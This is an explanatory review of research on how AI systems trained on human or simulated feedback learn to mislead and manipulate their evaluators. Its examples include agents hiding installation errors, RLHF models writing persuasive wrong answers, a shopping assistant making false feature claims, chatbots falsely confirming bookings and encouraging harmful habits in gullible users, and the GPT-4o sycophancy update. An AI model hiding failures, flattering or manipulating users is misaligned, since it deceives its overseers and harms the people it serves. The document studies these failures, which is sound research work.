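An agent can mislead its evaluator without having any goal about reward. An early example comes from 2017 work on human preferences by OpenAI and DeepMind. Evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object. On a flat screen this looked like a grasp, so evaluators approved of it, and their approval reinforced the behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

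The evaluators knew what they wanted and were wrong only about what had happened. The next section covers the separate problem of agents that change a person's preferences or state of mind.

### Altered evidence and flattering behaviour

The hand did not alter the camera, so by the earlier test it gamed the evaluator's observation rather than tampering with it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions this case alongside an experiment by Denison and colleagues. In that experiment, a language model edited a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that the model had completed a checklist. This was tampering, because the model changed the record that the evaluator relied on.

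Some cases are harder to classify. A software agent that installs a package can add `2>/dev/null` to its command, which discards error messages before they reach the log. Programmers often do this for innocent reasons, and the logging system still works. But if the installation fails, an evaluator who reads the log will not learn that it did. Under the definition by Everitt and colleagues, this is tampering if the designers were relying on errors to reach the log.

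### Training on what the evaluator believes

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when the evaluator sees less than the agent does. Let $s$ be everything that happens during one attempt at a task, and let $G(s)$ be its true return, the total reward it deserves. The evaluator sees only the observations $O(s)$, such as a log or a video. The evaluator uses them to form a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each course of events that might have produced them.

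The evaluator then compares two attempts using the same formula as in Christiano and colleagues' method, except that the totals are now the returns the evaluator *expects* under the belief $B$. The training procedure doesn't take this into account and treats each choice as a verdict on what really happened. With enough comparisons it learns, up to a constant,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

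$G_{\text{obs}}$ is the average return across everything the evaluator thinks might have happened, weighted by how likely it considers each possibility. $J$ is a policy's average true return, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its average $G_{\text{obs}}$. The designers want a high $J$, but training selects for a high $J_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent tries to install a program, fails, and hides the error, for a true return of −6. The evaluator sees a clean log and assigns probability 0.8 to a successful installation, worth 5, and 0.2 to the agent having changed nothing, worth 0. The rating is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, which is 10 above the true return. An agent that fails and reports the failure has a true return and a rating of −5. Training on these ratings therefore favors hiding the failure by nine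 points, even though its true return is one point lower.

Suppose the evaluator assigns probability $h$ to a hidden failure and divides the remaining probability as before. The rating becomes $4 - 10h$, so the agent gets a higher rating by hiding the error than by reporting it, unless the evaluator is more than 90% sure that the agent is hiding something.

In the example that Lang and colleagues analyse, an agent can get a better rating by hiding a failure, even though the evaluator never mistakes the failure for a success. The agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Successful installations always leave a message in the log, so if there is no message, the agent either hid a failure or never tried. The evaluator deducts 5 points for a visible failure, $5 + r$ for a hidden one, where $r$ is its extra dislike of concealment, and nothing for not trying.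 Hiding the failure therefore gets a better rating than reporting it as long as the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below $5/(5+r)$, which is about 83% if $r$ is 1.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe the possible distortions, Lang and colleagues define two errors for each attempt:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

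$E^+$ is the overestimation error, the amount by which the attempt looks better than it is. $E^-$ is the underestimation error, the amount by which it looks worse. They then compare a trained policy with a reference policy, here one that is truly optimal:

- The trained policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher too.
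- It shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true return $J$ is also lower.

Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

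Both problems can occur in the same task. In a second example, an agent has to install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too trusting, the agent does best by skipping the installation and letting the evaluator assume it worked. If the evaluator is too suspicious, the agent does best by turning on long, detailed logs that prove its success, even though the evaluator would rather not read them.

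Lang and colleagues compared a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ with one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. They proved that if the same state always produces the same observation, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

The reason takes only a few lines. An attempt's apparent return equals its true return plus any overestimate and minus any underestimate, so on average

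$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the bars mark averages. The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best one, but a lower $J$. The errors have to make up the difference, so the evaluator must overestimate the best-looking policy more or underestimate it less.

The theorem assumes that the truly best behaviour and the best-looking behaviour differ, but doesn't show how often they do. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who follows the choice formula exactly. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption, since they expect real people to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem also requires that the evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy, because an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would, on average, judge it correctly, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ would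 equal $J$.

These definitions don't require intent, so "deceptive" inflation can come from a habit the agent learned without meaning to deceive, like the robot hand's. The agent doesn't need direct access to the evaluator's screen either. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, so their model has no red arrow from the agent's action to the evaluator's observation. Removing that arrow would not remove the incentive to mislead. Their analysis leaves out agents that tell the evaluator how things went, such as an asset manager that reports imaginary profits. Allowing such reports could only give the agent more ways to mislead.

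The researchers ran experiments with a simulated evaluator on the two installation tasks. They fitted a reward function to the evaluator's choice probabilities, computed the best policy for it, and varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalties. In the CUDA task, the agent switched between hiding and reporting errors exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy task, the predictions failed in only four cases. These results confirm the algebra, but they aren't evidence about how human evaluators behave.

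### Language models and hurried judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks whose answers they could check independently. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

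Wen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, both small and now old. They trained the question-answering model once with a reward predictor built from human judgements of such arguments and once with a predictor built from general chatbot preferences. Because they lacked enough human data to train a predictor for programming, they first watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

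They then asked people to judge output from the models before and after training, without revealing which version had produced it. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers to the questions, giving them the passage and three minutes for each answer. They also hired 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

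| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific predictor | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general predictor | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved. The false positive rate in the last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain its rise. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

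The untrained question-answering model often made its errors easy to spot, for example by defending answer A and then concluding that B was right. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Because this code was hard to read, evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but it was the only one of the two that passed all the tests the evaluator had written.

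The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

### Was the training realistic?

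Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended product of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published by ICLR Blogposts. When they reran the experiment, intending to build on it, they found that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

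The reason was in the code. In the question-answering task, neither reward predictor ever received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model received only the first few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage that averaged about 5,000. The critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as not containing enough information to answer the question. A model in that position can learn to be persuasive because it can't earn reward by being right.

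Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general predictor and gave both the predictor and the model the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at about 50%.

The critics then restored the missing-text problem but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the predictor's score rose, the pattern they define here as reward hacking. This doesn't fit their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking. The newer model, the added reasoning or both must explain part of the difference.

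Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the predictor to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

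Hurried people are poor judges, and the evaluators got about four in ten answers wrong even before training. But unlike the predictor, they could look things up in the passage, a difference the paper didn't mention. A developer who noticed that a reward predictor couldn't see the relevant text would normally treat it as a bug.

The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that answers had a tight length limit. This might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't test whether it did. The original finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers after training therefore still holds for the models that people judged, but it is in doubt how often normal training has this effect. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates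 an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings.

The flaw also makes the experiment a fairly good test of Lang and colleagues' theory. A predictor that isn't given the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator with a limited view, and training against it produced behaviour that looked better than it was. The rerun also shows that making a model more capable doesn't necessarily make it more misleading. A stronger model may be better at fooling people, but it can also earn more reward by answering correctly if it has the information it needs and the predictor can recognise a right answer.

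### The shopping assistant

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant that knows more about the products than its customer does. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The customer sees three products and their prices and asks which has a required feature. Depending on the version of the scenario, the assistant knows that the cheapest product has the feature, knows that it doesn't, or has no information either way.

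The researchers compared models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

| What the assistant knows about the feature | Claims the product has it, before training | Claims the product has it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

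In one conversation, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. The untrained model recommends a $302 machine that has one. The trained model recommends a $268 machine whose filter type is unknown, calling it the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement".

The trained model still seemed to have accurate beliefs. Liang and colleagues measured these beliefs by recording the probability the model gave to each answer to a multiple-choice question. They found that its claims to customers tracked its beliefs much less closely after training. The method is crude, as they acknowledge, but the result suggests that training changed the model's claims more than its beliefs.

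These models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained them on feedback from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of from people. Llama played the customers and rated the assistant. A language model also classified the claims counted in the table, which is a fairly simple job because it only has to decide whether the assistant said that a product had the feature.

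The study's other measurements are less reliable. OpenAI's o3-mini model counted four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and paltering (true statements that mislead). When 1,200 people judged a sample of replies for these, they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 for vague "weasel words" to 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority of raters in 70 to 90% of cases, but the majority view means little when raters agree so little. In a follow-up study, people mostly accepted the model's verdicts after reading its reasons, but the reasons may have persuaded them even where the verdicts were wrong.

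*RLHS* includes an experiment in which 200 real people each shopped with the help of one of two assistants. The first was trained on immediate satisfaction, and the second on ratings given after a simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. The participants rated their assistant twice, before and after finding out whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
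|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have found the two assistants equally good. No group in the experiment used the untrained model, so the experiment can't show how much training on immediate ratings harmed real customers.

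### Correcting for what the evaluator cannot see

The white lines and the delayed ratings both work by giving the evaluator better information. Delayed ratings need an outcome that someone can know or simulate. The shop's simulator could use a list of product features, but a hidden bug in a program might go unnoticed for years. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulator removes the assistant's incentive to raise false hopes, as long as the simulator's predictions don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

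If the evaluator's view can't be improved, the training procedure might instead account for its limits. For the robot hand, Lang and Forré suggest asking what the evaluator *believed* the hand had done. If the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, so training could credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering.

Lang and colleagues worked out how much this can achieve if the procedure knows the evaluator's belief $B$ exactly. Even with unlimited feedback, it can determine the true return $G$ only up to

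$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is any return function that averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form. They call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity. The constant doesn't matter because it raises every option equally, but $G'$ can change which behaviour is best.

In the invented example, a clean log got a rating of 4 because the evaluator thought a success, worth 5, had probability 0.8 and no change, worth 0, had probability 0.2. The rating would also be 4 if a success were worth 2.5 and no change were worth 10, but an agent trained on those values would do nothing. Even a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly can't tell which set of values is right unless some other observation distinguishes the two outcomes.

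The CUDA task has this kind of ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two outcomes. A learned reward could then be very high for success with suppressed errors, and the agent would suppress errors even though the model of the evaluator is correct. The NumPy task has no such ambiguity, so the feedback determines the true return.

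Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small tests, two for each task. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of them, and the corrected version found it in three. Ambiguity remained in both CUDA tests. The corrected version failed in one, and they attributed its success in the other to luck. They also constructed a case in which a reward function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than standard training does.

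Nobody has a complete description of what an evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in $B$ lead to small errors in the inferred return, but only if there is no ambiguity to begin with. The correction also requires a reward predictor with access to what actually happened, which the predictors in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task lacked.

Assigning a probability to every possible course of events is also unrealistic, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the value of each feature from that of the others. The listed features can differ from the evaluator's own, provided that a linear formula can convert the listed features into the evaluator's in a way that fits what the evaluator believes about each observation.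 Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internals of a large AI model, which may already represent most of the things people care about. The proposal is still theoretical, and no experiment has shown that the features a model has learned would cover what a human evaluator has in mind.

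## How can an agent change the person who gives the feedback?

Better evidence helps evaluators only if they keep judging by the same standard and remain free to report what they think. An agent that can affect the evaluator may be able to change that standard or take away that freedom. Everitt and Hutter draw this influence in their graph as a red arrow from the agent's action to the evaluator.

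### Threats, drugs and false memories

Everitt and Hutter describe three hypothetical ways to use this arrow. The first is coercion, as with the household robot that threatens to break its owner's vinyl records. The robot also breaks records if anyone comes too close or if the power from its charging outlet drops, so the owner can't unplug it. The second is the drug that makes people approve of anything, which Everitt and Hutter call hedonium. The third is false memory, where an AI uses subtle cues to make its supervisor remember something very good that it supposedly did, for which it still seems to be owed a reward.

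The fingerprint lock and the encryption on the owner's remote control ensure that the signal comes from the owner and arrives unaltered, but the robot could still change which signal the owner sends by tampering with the records. Better security could even make matters worse for the owner, because an agent that can't forge the signal has more reason to influence the person who sends it.

A threatened owner still knows that the robot is behaving badly, and could tell somebody out of the robot's hearing. By the test used earlier, this is gaming, because the owner's judgement is intact but the button presses no longer reflect it. Everitt and Hutter similarly treat it as a flaw that was already there, since what people do under threat is a poor measure of their interests. The drug and the false memories are tampering, because they alter the supervisor. They are also harder to detect, because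 the supervisor means the high reward and would say so if asked. Someone would have to compare the supervisor's judgement with a record from before the change, or with the judgement of a person the agent hasn't reached.

A reward predictor doesn't solve the problem, because it learns from the same person. Everitt and Hutter point out that human feedback can no longer correct the predictor once the agent controls that feedback. They also proved that when a person supplies the reward directly, any course of events that brings the maximum reward at every step is optimal for a standard agent, whatever the agent did to get it. Such an agent takes no account of harm to the person unless the harm lowers the reward.

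### A chatbot trained on simulated users

Chatbots can encourage, reassure and persuade the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' ratings would teach a chatbot to do this in harmful ways. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training.

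Language models also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round of training, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process. There were four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What the user brings | What tends to earn a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
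|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as gambling or taking drugs | Encouragement | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or reservation, which the booking tool fails to make | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something risky for the first time | Trying it, because the simulated user then has a good experience | To play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
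| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction considers selling medication from her workplace to pay for more cards. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The false booking confirmations are hidden errors like those in the previous section, but the other behaviours don't depend on hiding what the chatbot did.

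### Finding the 2%

Many real people would not thank a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group who didn't. The chatbot received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

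A little arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains $a$ points of reward with a gameable user and loses $b$ points with anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, harmful replies pay only if

$$0.02\,a > 0.98\,b$$

which requires $a$ to be more than 49 times $b$. If it can tell them apart, it can gain $a$ with each gameable user and lose nothing with the others. The size of the group then matters only because training has to include enough of its members for the chatbot to learn the pattern.

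The chatbot could also learn whom to target from notes that didn't mention gullibility. In another experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and learned faster than when the notes described gullible people. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. When the notes and opening messages gave no clue, the chatbot had to work out who was gameable from the rest of the conversation. It was less accurate, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

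### Attempts to fix the chatbot

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety data into the training data throughout training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users) and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded the problem was solved. The tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model when 2% of therapy users were gameable.

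They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was worse at recognising this than the false claims. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that remained.

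Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one example, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take a small amount to get through the week. The chatbot writes that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like a plan to manipulate him, but the researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply.

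### From simulated users to real ones

Experiments with simulated users can show what training will do if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many such people there are. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it might seem, because training led to harmful replies even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded them. They admit that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took up a harmful habit were pleased with the result.

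The experiment is also weaker evidence about *changing* people than about exploiting them. In the therapy and politics settings, the researchers' prompts fixed what the user would reward, and the chatbot learned to supply it. The chatbot affected what users did later only in the advice setting. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" for this reason, and consider "tampering" more suitable for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to someone's values. Their conversations also lasted only one or two turns. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse.

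Developers have since trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for Meta's chatbot partly to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. In a live test, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the version without this training, and its tone was more cheerful. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. Its score from a separate predictor of helpfulness fell by 16%.

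The chatbot had learned when people click on hearts, but Han and colleagues didn't measure whether it had changed the people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), another account of chatbots in production, also found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers judged predictors of user reactions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies.

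Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked more directly at whether people change. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

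In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, and those users had often expressed regret. This is roughly what one would expect if people can object only to harms they notice, since someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory is likely to approve of the conversation.

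These are observations of ordinary use, so they can't show how the same people would have rated a different reply, or that training on ratings caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward predictor, using artificial prompts designed to bring out harmful replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies made little difference to how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Selecting replies with the predictor was therefore less harmful than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it did little to prevent disempowering replies.

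An experiment gives better evidence that a chatbot can change someone. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Cheng and colleagues (2025) on real conflicts between people, in which talking to a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair the relationship.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known product failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

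OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, said that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

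The failure got through testing partly because people liked the new model. It did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It decided to go by the users' approval rather than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI's accounts mostly suggest that the update exploited tastes its users already had rather than changing the users. People in the trial liked the model, as one would expect if it appealed to an existing taste for agreement. The company began withdrawing the update within days, and neither account reports measuring anyone's preferences before and after using it. Fuelling someone's anger affects their state of mind, so the model may well have changed some people for a while. But nothing in the accounts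 suggests that training had rewarded it for making users easier to please.

People's preference for agreement is also weaker than this account might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between AI replies. For each collection, they calculated the gap between how often people preferred the more agreeable reply and how often they preferred the less agreeable one, subtracting the second from the first. A positive gap means that people tended to choose agreement.

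| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid or recruited annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall gaps are small, and often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But the values in the last column differ greatly between collections. When people on an open website were wrong about a moral or personal matter, they clearly favoured replies that supported them. The annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured replies that did not. Developers can therefore partly control how much their feedback data rewards flattery by choosing whom to ask and what to ask them. The GPT-4o update used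 ratings from ChatGPT's own users, whose situation is most like that of the people on the open website.

### Making people easier to please

Systems that recommend videos, posts or products have the same incentive over a longer period. Someone's tastes affect how often they click, and what they see may affect their tastes. A system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by matching its recommendations to a person's current tastes or by changing those tastes so that the person clicks more.

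Suppose a reader clicks on 40% of gardening stories and 30% of stories that provoke outrage. Each outrage story raises the chance of a click on the next one by one percentage point, up to 80%, while the reader's interest in gardening stays the same. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click always chooses gardening and gets about 40 clicks over 100 stories. A system that shows only outrage stories gets fewer clicks at first, catches up after 21 stories and finishes with about 67. It has made the reader easier to satisfy without finding a story that the original reader would have preferred to gardening.

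The numbers are invented. The argument holds only if the person's tastes respond to what they see and the system can benefit from the change later. If outrage stories had no lasting effect, or if the reader left after 20 stories, gardening stories would be the better choice.

Williams and colleagues cite two studies, by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), as empirical demonstrations that recommender systems can acquire incentives to influence their users in harmful ways. Both studies used simulated users whose tastes changed according to rules the researchers had chosen. Reinforcement learning can find the changes in taste that increase reward under such rules, but a simulation can't show whether real tastes follow similar ones. Carroll and colleagues also proposed estimating how a system would shift its users' preferences and penalising unwanted shifts. But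 some shifts are welcome. A penalty on every departure from a person's old tastes would discourage the system from suggesting an unfamiliar recipe that the person doubts but would love after trying it.

There is little evidence from real products. To establish that a system changes people because doing so increases its reward, researchers would need to compare similar people who received different treatment over weeks or months, and show that training had favoured the system's behaviour *because* of its effect on those people. Cheng and colleagues made a shorter comparison of this kind, but their experiment doesn't show what training had favoured. Han and colleagues trained on real reactions, but counted only the reactions. Sharma and colleagues found people who had adopted false beliefs and approved of the conversations, but couldn't show that training on approval had caused this.

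The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because developers have good reasons to measure satisfaction over a longer period. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Han and colleagues suggest exploring signals such as trust and whether users come back. This should discourage flattery that people soon regret. But in the example of the gardening reader, the system with the longer time horizon is the one that changes the reader. A long-term measure protects people from this only if they would still object to the change afterward.

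### How stable are stated preferences?

So far we have assumed that the person had a definite preference before the agent interfered. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption using choice blindness, a method from psychology. An experimenter secretly swaps the option someone chose for one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice.

Wu recruited 50 people online to do a standard feedback task. Each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and chose the better one. After half of these choices, participants saw a single reply on a new page, were told they had selected it, and were asked why. In four cases per person, the reply was actually the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%).

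One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that discussed the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

That example suggests that people will defend anything, but it was not typical:

| What the participant's explanation referred to | Cases out of 200 |
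|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) |
| The reply they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The reply they had rejected | 42 (21%) |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

In about a third of cases, participants apparently still remembered why they had made their original choice. Others may have noticed something odd without mentioning it. The 91% figure therefore overstates how easily people's preferences can be replaced, and the 21% who justified the wrong reply are a better measure. Language models first sorted these explanations, though Wu says all the classifications were then checked by hand. An ordinary feedback platform would have stored the original choice as soon as the participant clicked, so the swap would not have corrupted the data.

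Earlier experiments that Wu cites had more worrying results. When experimenters swapped people's choices between photographs of faces, the swaps influenced which faces those people preferred later. When they secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, voting intentions shifted. People can thus come to prefer what they falsely believe they chose. This makes Everitt and Hutter's false-memory scenario more plausible, since the experimenters needed only sleight of hand or an altered form. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could do something similar by giving a user a false account of what they had said they liked. In these experiments, though, the researchers devised the deception, and no agent had learned it from feedback.

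People noticed only 13% of the swaps between faces, but between a third and a half of the swaps involving their moral and political attitudes. Wu's participants were comparing unfamiliar pieces of text in which they had little at stake. They agreed with the choices already recorded in the dataset only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Preferences like these would probably be the easiest for an agent to alter, and reward predictors learn from large numbers of them.

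## Where does legitimate influence on a person end and manipulation begin?

The experimenters who secretly swapped people's choices were obviously tricking them. Most influence is harder to judge, because a useful assistant has to inform people, teach them and sometimes change their minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system tried to talk 2,190 people out of conspiracy theories. After three rounds of conversation, their belief had fallen by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later.

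Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that a program's choice of maths exercises for students would then count as manipulation. Such a program earns its reward by changing what students believe about maths, which it must do to be useful.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows the same problem in a small simulated game. One agent knows a number and another bets on it. The informed agent usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. Without restrictions, it learned to tell the truth except in those cases. When the researchers removed its influence over the bet during training, it stopped deceiving the other agent, but it also learned nothing, because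 influencing the bet was its only way to score.

So designers need a way to tell good influence from bad. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to do this, and warn that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational and emotional support.

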